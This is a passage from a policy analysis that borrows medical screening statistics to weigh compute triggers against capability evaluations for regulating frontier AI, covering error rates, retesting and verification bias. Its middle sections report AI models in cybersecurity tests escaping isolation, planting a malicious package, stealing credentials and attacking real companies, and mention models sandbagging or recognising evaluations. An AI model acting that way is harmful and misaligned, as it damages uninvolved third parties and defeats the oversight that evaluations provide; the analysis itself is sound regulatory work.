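The evaluators should also state a margin for elicitation, setting the threshold below the level of real concern to allow for abilities they failed to bring out. On one of the automated virology tasks, which had a threshold of 0.80, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 and Mythos Preview scored 0.81. Better tools could easily make up that difference. If earlier models had typically gained 0.10 in the year after their first test, the regulator could set the threshold at 0.70, and both models would test positive.

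Such margins are hard to estimate. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale, but the company conceded in 2024 that its methods could not confidently predict how capabilities would grow over that range. A rough margin based on past models is still better than no margin. Margins also give developers a reason to improve their elicitation, since a regulator could allow a smaller one for developers whose first scores have held up well.

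Finally, evaluators need an "inconclusive" verdict, like the indeterminate category in lung screening, and the regulator has to decide in advance what happens after one. In the virology trial, for example, an average below 1.8 fatal mistakes could count as positive and one above 6 (an invented figure) as negative. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would be inconclusive. The Active Site trial would also be inconclusive, because it found no statistically significant difference but its data still allow for a large one.

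The follow-up should be a different kind of test, with a deadline and safeguards in the meantime. If the result is still unclear at the deadline, the model should be subject to the same safeguards as one that tested positive, but the regulator should record it separately from confirmed cases so that it doesn't distort the accuracy figures. Developers control access to their models and could otherwise benefit from delay, so this rule would give them a reason to help finish the test.

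## Comparing the tiered design with a single threshold

A confirmatory evaluation clears many harmless models that a compute trigger has flagged, but it also clears some dangerous ones. Whether adding it is worthwhile depends mostly on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to restrict a harmless one. We can use the earlier example of 1,000 models, 10 of them dangerous, to calculate the point at which the two designs are equally good.

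### Three designs for the same 1,000 models

The trigger keeps its sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.92. Suppose the evaluation has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, and inconclusive results count as positive. These figures are also invented. The regulator restricts every model still flagged at the end, for example by delaying its release or limiting who can use it.

The tiered design follows the all-positive rule. If the tests make their errors independently, the chance that both catch a dangerous model is the product of the two sensitivities (Se):

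net sensitivity = Se1 × Se2 = 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765

The trigger wrongly flags 8% of harmless models and the evaluation 5%, so both flag 0.4%. The net specificity follows from the two specificities (Sp):

net specificity = 1 − (1 − Sp1) × (1 − Sp2) = 1 − 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.996

The table compares this design with two simpler ones. The fractions are averages over many groups of 1,000 models.

| | Compute alone | Evaluation of every model | Compute, then evaluation |
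|---|---|---|---|
| Full evaluations | 0 | 1,000 | 88 |
| Dangerous models restricted | 9 | 8.5 | 7.65 |
| Dangerous models missed | 1 | 1.5 | 2.35 |
| Harmless models restricted | 79 | 50 | 4 |
| Share of restrictions that are right | 10% | 15% | 66% |

The compute trigger alone misses the fewest dangerous models, but nine out of ten of the models it restricts are harmless. Evaluating every model is expensive and still restricts about 50 of the 990 harmless models, because the evaluation has a 5% error rate. The tiered design removes 75 of the compute trigger's 79 wrongful restrictions but misses 1.35 more dangerous models, so it avoids about 56 wrongful restrictions for each additional miss.

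Real tests show the same pattern. *A Cost-Effective Two-Step Approach for Multi-Cancer Early Detection in High-Risk Populations* describes a programme in which people who tested positive for cancer took a second test. Specificity rose from 91.0% to 99.3%, but sensitivity fell from 49.9% to 39.9%, so the second test missed a fifth of the cancers the first had found.

Böttcher and Felder (2025) explain in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* that the order of the tests changes the expected cost of testing but not the tests' combined accuracy. If the regulator evaluated models before checking their compute, it would restrict the same 12 or so models but need 1,000 evaluations instead of 88.

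A model that passes the evaluation is more likely to be dangerous than one that the trigger never flagged. The evaluation clears about 77 of the 88 flagged models, and 1.35 of those (1.8%) are dangerous, compared with 0.1% of unflagged models and 1% of all models before any test. Because cleared models are still more likely than average to be dangerous, a regulator has good reason to keep some light duties on them, such as reporting incidents.

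### How costly a miss has to be

To compare the designs on a single scale, let one wrongful restriction be the unit of cost. Suppose that an evaluation costs a tenth of a unit, and that missing a dangerous model costs M units more than restricting it. The total costs are then:

compute alone: 79.2 + M

compute, then evaluation: (88.2 × 0.1) + 3.96 + 2.35M = 12.78 + 2.35M

The two totals are equal when 1.35M = 66.42, or when M is about 49. The tiered design has a lower total than compute alone only if a miss is less than about 49 times as bad as a wrongful restriction. Evaluating every model gives a total of 149.5 + 1.5M, which is higher than compute alone for any value of M.

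If an evaluation costs $1 million, then a wrongful restriction costs $10 million and the break-even cost of a miss is about $490 million. The cost of a miss, M, is an expected cost because attackers might never use a missed model. If the model had a 5% chance of leading to an attack that caused $10 billion of damage, the expected cost would be $500 million, just above break-even.

Doctors face the same choice when a patient has tested positive and could either start treatment or have another test. Böttcher and Felder give a formula for the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat without testing further:

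threshold = (Sp × L − T) / (Sp × L + (1 − Se) × B)

Here Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity of the further test, T is its cost, L is the loss from treating a healthy patient, and B is the benefit of treating a sick one. With the AI figures (Se = 0.85, Sp = 0.95, T = 0.1, L = 1 and B = 49.2), the threshold is 0.85 / 8.33, or 10.2%, which equals the share of flagged models that are dangerous. If missing a dangerous model does more harm than these figures assume, the threshold drops below 10.2% and the regulator should restrict flagged models without evaluating them. Böttcher and Felder applied their method to tests for prostate cancer, bowel cancer and heart disease, and found that a single test is sometimes the best choice.

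Few regulators could say how many wrongful restrictions they would accept to avoid missing one dangerous model. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest the easier question of how high a risk must be before a doctor acts on it. A doctor who would do a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer accepts nine unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same reasoning, a regulator that would restrict a model with only a 2% chance of being dangerous treats a miss as 49 times as bad as a wrongful restriction. If it would act at an even lower risk, it should prefer compute alone to this version of the tiered design.

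Vickers and colleagues reach a similar result with a hypothetical prostate study. In their example, 10% of men with a raised PSA level have high-grade cancer, almost the same as the share of flagged AI models that are dangerous. Using a statistical model to choose which men to biopsy gives better results than biopsying them all, unless the doctor would order a biopsy at a risk below 2% or 3%.

### A more lenient cut-off for the evaluation

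The break-even point is so low because the evaluation misses 15% of the dangerous models it examines. Suppose that the regulator lowers the evaluation's cut-off, which raises its sensitivity to 0.97 and reduces its specificity to 0.80. The tiered design then misses 10 − (9 × 0.97) = 1.27 dangerous models and restricts 79.2 × 0.20 = 15.84 harmless ones. Its total cost is:

(88.2 × 0.1) + 15.84 + 1.27M = 24.66 + 1.27M

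This equals the harm from screening by compute alone when 0.27M = 54.54, so M is about 202. The looser evaluation restricts four times as many harmless models as the strict one, but it is better if a miss does more harm than 11 wrongful restrictions. Even a second stage meant mainly to clear harmless models should flag a model unless there is strong evidence that it is harmless.

The next table gives the total cost of each design for four values of M. The last row shows an any-positive rule, under which the regulator restricts every model above the trigger and uses the strict evaluation to look for dangerous ones below it.

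| Design | M = 10 | M = 50 | M = 200 | M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 89 | 129 | 279 | 1,079 |
| Evaluation of every model | 165 | 225 | 450 | 1,650 |
| Compute, then strict evaluation | 36 | 130 | 483 | 2,363 |
| Compute, then loose evaluation | 37 | 88 | 279 | 1,295 |
| Restrict above the trigger, evaluate the rest | 217 | 223 | 246 | 366 |

Screening by compute alone is not the cheapest design at any value of M. When misses are moderately costly, evaluating the flagged models saves money. When one miss costs more than about 171 wrongful restrictions, the regulator does better to leave the flagged models restricted and use its evaluations on the others, because the one dangerous model below the trigger is then the largest expense.

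But that design needs 912 evaluations, which would take about 25 years at the earlier estimate of 36 a year for the EU's unit. Even the 88 evaluations in the tiered design would take about two and a half years. A regulator with so few staff may have to use compute alone to screen for very serious dangers, even though a design it can't staff would work better.

An evaluation's price affects the choice less than its sensitivity does. Lowering the price from a tenth of the cost of a wrongful restriction to a fiftieth would raise the break-even point for the strict version only from 49 to 54. But if an evaluation cost more than about 85% as much as a wrongful restriction, the strict version would be worse than a compute threshold alone, whatever the cost of a miss. This can happen when the restriction is very light. For example, publishing a report may cost a developer less than an evaluation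 to prove that the report isn't needed, so a single compute threshold is a sensible trigger for such duties.

### When both tests make the same mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the trigger and the evaluation make errors independently. This assumption can be badly wrong, as data in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) show. Patients in Oxford with bowel symptoms took the same kind of stool test twice. Of the 1,299 without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time. If the errors had been independent, about 11 of those 129 would have tested positive again, but 63 did, presumably because whatever caused the first false alarm was often still there.

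Statisticians allow for this with a covariance, which measures how much more often two tests agree than they would by chance. Mathevon, Foucras and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, give the formulas for two tests in sequence:

net sensitivity = Se1 × Se2 + covariance on dangerous models

net specificity = 1 − [(1 − Sp1) × (1 − Sp2) + covariance on harmless models]

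Positive covariance therefore raises net sensitivity and lowers net specificity. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives the upper limit of the covariance for dangerous models as the smaller of the two sensitivities minus their product, which here is 0.85 − 0.765 = 0.085. The same rule applied to the specificities gives a limit of 0.92 − 0.874 = 0.046 for harmless models.

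At that limit, both tests flag 0.004 + 0.046 = 5% of harmless models, because the trigger has already flagged every harmless model that would fail the evaluation. Wrongful restrictions therefore rise from 4 to about 50. If the overlap is also complete on dangerous models, the tiered design misses 1.5 of them. Evaluating all 1,000 models would give the same results, but the tiered design needs only 88 evaluations.

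The second row of the table below uses the correlations that Fanshawe and colleagues measured between the two stool tests, 0.667 in patients with cancer and 0.479 in those without. A correlation is a covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The figure for patients with cancer is very uncertain because it comes from only ten people.

| Overlap between the two tests | Harmless models restricted | Dangerous models missed | Break-even cost of a miss |
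|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2.35 | 49 |
| As in the repeated stool tests | 32 | 1.6 | 60 |
| Complete on harmless and dangerous models | 50 | 1.5 | 42 |
| Complete on harmless models only | 50 | 2.35 | 15 |

Overlap on dangerous models helps the tiered design, because the evaluation then tends to detect the ones that the trigger sends it. Overlap on harmless models makes the second stage much less useful. The last row is the most worrying for AI, because large harmless models tend to score well on tests of knowledge. There is no equally strong reason to expect overlap on dangerous models.

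Tests can even err in opposite directions. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives the example of antibody and viral tests for COVID-19. Antibodies can take weeks to appear, and by then the infection may have cleared and a viral test is likely to be negative. Something similar could happen with AI if the dangerous models trained with the most compute are also the best at recognising when they are being tested. In the worst case, all 1.5 of the evaluation's expected misses would be models that the trigger had flagged, and the tiered design would miss 2.5 dangerous models.

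Choosing tests that work in different ways reduces the overlap but may not remove it. Mathevon and colleagues tested 1,197 French sheep for a bowel infection, using two blood tests for antibodies and a faecal test for bacterial DNA. Statistical models that treated the blood and faecal results as independent always fitted the data worse and gave higher estimates of accuracy. The dependence was clearest in the tests' errors on uninfected animals. A regulator that multiplies the accuracy figures of two very different AI tests could make the same mistake and expect too few false alarms.

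### When 30% of the models are dangerous

The tiered design does much worse when dangerous models are common. The table uses the same accuracy figures and independent errors as before, but with 300 of the 1,000 models dangerous.

| | Compute alone | Evaluation of every model | Compute, then evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full evaluations | 0 | 1,000 | 326 |
| Dangerous models missed | 30 | 45 | 70.5 |
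| Harmless models restricted | 56 | 35 | 2.8 |
| Share of restrictions that are right | 83% | 88% | 99% |

The tiered design has the best positive predictive value in the table, but it misses more than twice as many dangerous models as compute alone. Its total loss is 35.4 + 70.5M, compared with 56 + 30M for compute alone, so its loss is lower only if M is less than about 0.5. This means the regulator would have to consider restricting a harmless model at least twice as bad as missing a dangerous one. With the looser evaluation, the tiered design has the lower loss only if M is less than 1.5. Passing the strict evaluation is also weak evidence that a flagged model is safe, because 43% of the flagged models that pass are dangerous.

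The first stage also saves less work. It avoids 674 evaluations, compared with 912 in the original example. It misses 25.5 more dangerous models than evaluating everything would, whereas the original example missed only 0.85 more. In a group of 20 models, the trigger would save about 13 evaluations and let through one extra dangerous model in every two such groups. As with the models above 10^26 FLOP, the regulator would do better to evaluate the whole group.

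Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, found the same effect when they simulated COVID-19 testing in 100,000 people. The first test was a rapid test with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 97%. Only people who tested positive then took a laboratory test, which had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%.

The same sequence of tests was a poor choice for a hospital and a reasonable one for a border. In the hospital, where 20% of patients were infected, the sequence missed 7,400 of the 20,000 infections, 5,400 more than the laboratory test alone would have missed, and avoided only 1,552 false positives. At the border, where 0.05% of travellers were infected, it needed 3,034 laboratory tests instead of 100,000. By the same formulas, it would miss about 14 more infections than the laboratory test alone and avoid about 1,940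 false positives.

### The dispute over one stage or two

Much of the disagreement about AI thresholds comes from different assumptions about the figures in these tables.

Heim and Koessler want to use compute as a filter, followed by evaluations, and they object to restricting a model because of a compute flag alone. They argue that a crude measure of risk should trigger light, provisional requirements, while a better measure can justify burdensome, lasting ones. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the best cut-off can be much lower when a flag leads only to an evaluation. They make an exception for thresholds so high that they affect only a few well-resourced companies, which could face firm requirements based on compute alone.

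Other regulators also use a simple measurement to decide what to examine more closely. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a thorough ecological risk assessment only if it does. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their systemic risks. These precedents show that the design is practical, but not how many dangerous cases it misses.

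Their position is weakest on the evaluation's sensitivity. They write that it is hard to prove that a model lacks a capability, that this could produce many false negatives, and that companies or deceptive models could underperform on purpose. Yet they would let developers drop precautionary measures when further analysis finds them unnecessary. If the strict evaluation caught only half of the dangerous models it examined, the tiered design would be better than a compute threshold alone only if missing a dangerous model did less harm than about 15 wrongful restrictions.

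That doubt leads some people to favour relying on compute alone. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would stop anyone from training a model above a set amount of compute. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues argue in the paper that evaluations of dangerous capabilities can't detect kinds of failure nobody has thought of. A compute limit doesn't require a list of dangers, and it applies before a model exists, whereas an evaluation comes too late if the danger arises during training.

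They dispute the sensitivity of 0.85 used for the evaluation in the calculation, because it can only describe known dangers. If half of the dangerous models are dangerous in ways no evaluator has anticipated, and the evaluation misses all of those, its overall sensitivity drops to 0.425. The break-even harm of a miss then drops to that of about 13 wrongful restrictions. They would also set M far higher than most regulators would, since the harms they fear include permanent loss of human control over AI.

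The argument is strong for dangers that come only with very large models. But nobody knows how sensitive a compute limit is to unknown dangers either, and a small model could have one. The proposal also makes each false alarm more harmful, because banning the training of a harmless model loses all of its benefits, and no later test can show that the ban was wrong.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also rely on evaluations. They accept that better training methods will make any fixed limit obsolete, so they would use broad capability tests to adjust it whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. Until evaluations improve, they want a large safety margin. They would use evaluations to correct the limit for future models rather than to clear individual ones, so a poor evaluation would put the limit in the wrong place but would not clear a particular dangerous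 model for release.

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) takes the opposite approach and tests capability without a compute trigger. The order gives no reason for omitting one, but its stated purpose suggests why. In it, the government promises not to hold back innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and its security concerns are mainly about cyberattacks. Given those priorities, a compute trigger would flag too many models that have no special hacking ability.

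This position rests on different assumptions about the evaluation's cost and specificity. In the three-design table, evaluating every model does badly because each evaluation is expensive and 5% of harmless models fail it. Suppose instead that an automated benchmark costs a thousandth of a wrongful restriction and has a specificity of 0.99, with sensitivity still at 0.85. Testing all 1,000 models then costs 10.9 + 1.5M, which is less than either compute alone or the tiered design if M, the cost of a miss, is between about 12 and 137 wrongful restrictions. The lower cost is not enough by itself, because with the original specificity of 0.95, testing every model would be the best of the three designs only if M were between about 55 and 57.

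The order falls short of that ideal in several ways. If four of the ten dangerous models were dangerous only in biology, a cyber benchmark with a sensitivity of 0.85 for hacking would catch at most 5.1 of the ten. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommend adding other dangers to the test. They also want it to cover models kept for internal use, because developers use their most capable models internally, often long before release.

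Too little time may also reduce the evaluation's sensitivity. The same researchers report that outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them, and want agencies to have the full 30 days the order allows. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that dangerous models could escape attention if the review is too short, the criteria are too narrow or major developers decline to take part. A mandatory compute trigger would help if developers decline, because the government would at least know which large models it had not seen.

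The remaining position is that regulators don't have to choose. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, lists researchers who favour compute thresholds, others who reject them as poor proxies for risk, and a third group that would combine them with closer measures of risk. The paper mainly argues that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, should help scientists agree on such questions. But it also suggests that thresholds based on both compute and evaluation results "may yield Pareto improvements", meaning they could do better in some respects without doing worse in any. This conflicts with the tables' assumption that a model below the compute cut-off is never examined further.

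Bommasani gives no worked example, but the 1,000 models can serve as one. Suppose the models flagged by the compute threshold go to the looser evaluation, and the 912 others take a cheap benchmark that catches half of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. About 10 more models then go to the same evaluation. If all errors are independent, this hybrid needs 98 evaluations, misses 0.8 dangerous models and restricts 18 harmless ones, compared with 1 missed and 79 restricted using compute alone.

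The hybrid therefore makes fewer errors of both kinds than compute alone. Its total cost, about 27 + 0.8M, is also lower at every value of M, though it is not quite a Pareto improvement because someone has to pay for the evaluations. The benchmark adds little to the total cost. At $1,000 a model, the most Hobbhahn and colleagues would spend on running one benchmark, testing all 912 models would cost less than one full evaluation.

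The hybrid misses fewer dangerous models than a compute threshold alone only if its benchmark catches at least 28% of the dangerous models that used little compute. No regulator yet knows whether any existing benchmark catches that many.

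## Running the programme and checking what it misses

The comparison of designs assumed that evaluators examine every flagged model before it can do harm, that their results stay valid, and that the regulator knows how many dangerous models the trigger misses. None of this happens automatically. In medical screening, patients drop out between tests, cancers are found soon after a clear result, and programmes sometimes run for years before anyone shows that they save no lives.

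### Notices before and after training

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers send the regulator three notices: the first when they commit computing power to a large training run, a fuller one when that run ends, and the last when the model is finished. The first notice gives the regulator time to book evaluators, although there is no model to test yet. Evaluators can start work after the second, and the third covers whatever later training has added.

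An earlier first notice would be less reliable because, three to twelve months before training, a developer has only a rough design and an idea of how many chips it can get. Waiting until training ends would give an exact figure, but Erben and colleagues consider that too late for prevention.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate compute before the main training run. If the estimate is above the threshold, their notice to the Commission includes the figure and the method behind it. A provider with a lower estimate has to keep monitoring compute throughout the model's life, because later training may take the total over the threshold.

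The first notice would be more useful if it included predictions. Erben and colleagues cite a proposal that developers use early evaluations to forecast a model's test results. If the forecasts are badly wrong, the developer probably has a poor understanding of how its models improve, and the regulator could impose extra requirements.

### When the test itself does harm

Several incidents in 2026 showed that an AI model can do serious damage before its release. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests of the kind it regularly runs before a release. One outside partner built all the tests. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to released models, and each had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The testers told the models that they had no internet access, but a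 configuration error had left the connection open.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to its fictional target's, downloading user data and deleting records. The earliest incident, in January, involved an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.6.

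Anthropic believes that isolating the test from the internet would have prevented these four incidents, but isolation alone is not enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

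Colonoscopy can also do harm by occasionally perforating the bowel, but the person injured is the patient, whereas an AI test that goes wrong may harm companies that have never heard of it. Evaluators should therefore start with the least dangerous tests, such as written questions and short tasks on a computer with no network connection. They should run a realistic cyberattack only after someone other than the builder has checked the test environment, and only while a monitor that can stop the model is in place. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so a live monitor would have had time to act.

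### Models that stay inside the company

If models are screened only at release, a developer can use a dangerous model internally for months before anyone outside examines it. One of Anthropic's incidents involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role when the company's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July.

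It is uncertain whether European law covers such models. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that only helps researchers build the next model is a harder case, because the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Apollo Research concludes that the Act does not obviously cover internal models, but offers four readings that could include them. California's law, by contrast, explicitly mentions internal deployment.

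The American framework has a different gap, which concerns models that developers never plan to share. The White House order lets developers ask about models still under development, but it counts the 30 days of government access back from the planned release to other trusted partners, and these models have no such release date.

A regulator could avoid these gaps by tying the evaluation to first use instead of release. The developer would list every model above the compute cut-off, including unreleased ones, and evaluators would test each one before staff use it widely or let it work unattended. Developers could object that they have to use a model to find out what it can do, so the rule could let a small team experiment with it in an isolated environment until the evaluation is done. The regulator would still depend on developers to list their models honestly, because outsiders cannot reliably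 find out what a company runs internally.

### Safeguards while a result is pending

In bowel screening, many people with a positive stool test never have the colonoscopy. Zorzi and colleagues followed 111,423 people with positive tests in north-eastern Italy (*Non-compliance with colonoscopy after a positive faecal immunochemical test doubles the risk of dying from colorectal cancer*, 2022). About 21% did not have a colonoscopy. Over ten years, 16.0 per 1,000 of this group died of bowel cancer, compared with 6.8 per 1,000 of those who had one. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the missed examination may not explain the whole gap.

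Delay in follow-up also matters, though less at first. Corley and colleagues (2017) studied about 70,000 Americans who had a colonoscopy after a positive stool test. Doctors found cancer in 30 of every 1,000 people examined within 8 to 30 days and in 76 of every 1,000 who waited more than a year. The risk was not clearly higher until the wait reached about ten months.

Losses between the stages would be just as damaging for AI. In the example of 1,000 models, the trigger flags nine of the ten dangerous ones, and the strict evaluation detects 85% of the dangerous models it examines. If 21% of flagged models reached the public without the strict evaluation, the programme would stop about 6 dangerous models instead of 7.65. That reduction of about 1.6 is more than the one dangerous model the trigger misses.

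Temporary safeguards prevent this loss. If flagged models stay restricted until evaluators have examined them, a dangerous one can do less harm in the meantime. The restrictions burden developers of harmless models, about 17 of which would be among the 21%. Suitable safeguards include limiting access to a few known users, blocking risky requests, protecting the weights from theft and not publishing them. The restrictions would end after a negative result.

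European law already requires a provider that contests its model's classification to meet the resulting duties while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially or if the information it supplied was wrong. But the duties offer fairly light protection, because they do not require the provider to delay a release.

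The Commission also does not accept a provider's safeguards as a reason to remove its model from the class. This fits a definition of danger based on capability, because safeguards are like a treatment, and a patient who responds to treatment still had the disease. If a regulator stopped supervising every well-protected model, nobody would check whether the protection continued to work.

A time limit keeps temporary restrictions from becoming permanent, but its length affects which tests are possible. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a May draft of the American order allowed the government up to 90 days of access and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The signed order allows up to 30. Thirty days is enough for automated benchmarks and for a trial like Anthropic's virology test, in which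 each participant worked for 16 hours. The eight weeks of laboratory work in the Active Site trial would fit into 90 days but not 30, even with everything prepared in advance.

The American limit also works differently from a limit on safeguards, because the order doesn't make a developer wait for a favourable result. When the 30 days end, an untested model can go ahead as if it had passed. In the worked example, about one flagged model in ten is dangerous, which is a high risk to accept because evaluators ran out of time. Keeping the restrictions in place past the deadline would be safer. If the regulator caused the delay, the developer should be able to take the model to an approved outside evaluator.

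### When to test a model again

People with a clear stool test return for the next round because a tumour may have started to grow since. An AI model's weights do not change on their own, but people retrain models and build better tools for using them. A regulator therefore needs to decide which changes cancel an earlier result.

The Commission's guidelines treat anything the provider does to a model after the start of the main training run as part of the same model's life, but they treat changes by others differently. An update by the provider therefore requires no new classification. The provider of a model with systemic risk must still assess the model's risks throughout its life, with thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions.

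A company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model is in the systemic-risk class and the company cannot find out or estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a large model on a given amount of extra data takes more compute than training a small one. A company that exceeds the threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission, which presumes that the modified model is also in that class.

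Few modifications reach the one-third limit. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as a high threshold that leaves out most fine-tuning, and the guidelines call it "primarily forward-looking". Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so another company could use 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it before reaching the limit. A developer that used the same amount to train a model from scratch would be above the European threshold.

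The rule is a poor guide to when a model needs a new test. The reasoning training behind o1 brought a large improvement for probably less than 10% of the original compute. An outside company that improved a model with public weights as much, for the same share of compute, would stay far below the rule's one-third threshold. The rule does spare thousands of small developers from paperwork, so the Commission has a reason to keep it for that purpose and use something else to trigger retesting.

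Changes in a model's behaviour would be a more direct trigger. In October 2025 the European Commission published a collection of studies, including one on using such changes to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. One simple version would require developers to run the same inexpensive benchmarks before and after a modification. If a score rose by more than the usual variation between runs, the modified model would need a new evaluation, however much compute the modification used. The benchmarks would have to cover each danger separately.

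Models that nobody modifies also need retesting as tools improve. Their interval could depend on how close they came to the threshold:

time until retest = margin below the threshold / expected gain per year

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 on an automated virology task with a threshold of 0.80. If better tools raised scores by 0.10 a year, an invented rate, evaluators should test the model again after about five weeks. A model that scored 0.60 could wait two years. GÖTEBORG-2 similarly sets the date of a man's next test by his PSA level. Evaluators should always test the final version of a model with the best tools available before its developer publishes the weights, however recent the last result.

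### Why the trigger looks better than it is

To calculate a trigger's sensitivity, a regulator needs to know how many dangerous models the trigger failed to flag. A tiered programme doesn't normally look for them. If evaluators examine only flagged models, every dangerous model they find is one that the trigger caught, so its sensitivity seems to be 100%. Epidemiologists call this distortion *verification bias*.

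In *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias* (1983), Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for this bias. Researchers examine some of the people who tested negative and scale up the results to represent the whole group. If they examine a quarter of the group, each case they find counts as four.

In an invented example, evaluators examine all 88 flagged models and a random quarter of the 912 unflagged ones, without knowing in advance how many models are dangerous. They find nine dangerous models among those flagged and one in the unflagged sample.

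| | Models evaluated | Found dangerous | Found harmless | Estimated dangerous in whole group | Estimated harmless in whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 flagged | 88 | 9 | 79 | 9 | 79 |
| 912 not flagged | 228 | 1 | 227 | 4 | 908 |
| Total | 316 | 10 | 306 | 13 | 987 |

Without the correction, the trigger's sensitivity would seem to be 9 out of 10 (90%). With it, the estimate falls to 9 out of 13 (69%). The bias makes specificity look too low, because most of the harmless models that nobody examined were ones the trigger had correctly not flagged. Correcting for this raises specificity from 227 out of 306 (74%) to 908 out of 987 (92%).

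The correction works only if the examined models are typical of the others with the same trigger result. It would fail if developers with something to hide refused to take part, or if evaluators picked the models that looked most suspicious and treated them as a random sample.

Errors in the evaluation can do even more damage. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, it will produce about 11 false positives among the 227 in the sample. Scaling the sample up by four would turn these into about 45 extra dangerous models in the estimate and make the trigger look almost useless. Evaluators should therefore check every positive result from the sample with a different test or an expert panel before they count it.

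### Evaluating a sample of unflagged models

Few regulators could run 228 extra evaluations. Suppose a regulator instead evaluates 60 of the 912 unflagged models, chosen at random, and finds no dangerous ones. Some could still remain among the rest, and statisticians use the rule of three to estimate quickly how many. If a random sample of n contains no cases, the 95% upper limit for the share of cases in the whole group is about 3/n.

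The rule follows from the chance that a random sample contains no dangerous models. If a share p of the models is dangerous, that chance is (1 − p)^n for a sample of n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If all 60 sampled models are clean, the upper limit on p is therefore 3/60, or 5%, so up to about 46 of the 912 unflagged models could still be dangerous. To lower the limit to 1%, or about nine models, the regulator would need around 300 clean evaluations. These would take the EU's unit more than eight years at the earlier estimate of 36 a year.

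A random sample is also unlikely to find a single missed model. If there is one among the 912, a sample of 60 has a 6.6% chance of including it. The regulator could improve this chance by sampling more heavily from models that are likely to be missed, such as those just below the cut-off, those trained on biological sequences, those distilled from flagged models, and those that perform too well for their declared compute.

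For example, the regulator could put 120 models in a high-suspicion group, evaluate 40 of them, and spend the other 20 evaluations on the remaining 792. If screening missed a dangerous model and it is in the high-suspicion group, the chance of finding it rises to one in three. Each dangerous model found there would count as three in the estimate, because evaluators examined a third of the group. The drawback is weaker evidence about the remaining models. If all 20 evaluations there found nothing, the upper limit on the share of dangerous models would still be 15%, or about 119 models. The regulator therefore has to balance finding individual missed models against measuring the overall rate.

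The sample should also include models that the programme exempts. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the American framework would leave out cheaper open models. If a model's weights are public, evaluators can download and test it without the developer's cooperation, which removes one source of bias. If they found the model dangerous, it would be too late to withdraw it, but the result would show that the exemption is too broad and warn the people who defend likely targets.

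### Learning from incidents

Breast screening programmes also look for misses by reviewing interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. Radiologists re-examine the earlier images to see whether the cancer was visible. If it was, someone misread the image. If not, the tumour may have grown quickly or mammography may be unable to show it, and better training for radiologists would not have helped.

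A review of a serious AI incident could trace the model's path through the programme in the same way.

| What reviewers find | What failed | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger never flagged the model | Trigger | Lower the cut-off or add another trigger |
| The developer released it before the evaluation ended | Follow-up | Strengthen temporary safeguards or hire more evaluators |
| The evaluation cleared it | Evaluation | Improve elicitation or lower the threshold |
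| Someone modified it after it passed | Retesting rule | Retest after smaller changes |
| The evaluation flagged it, but attackers got past the safeguards | Treatment | Test safeguards more thoroughly |

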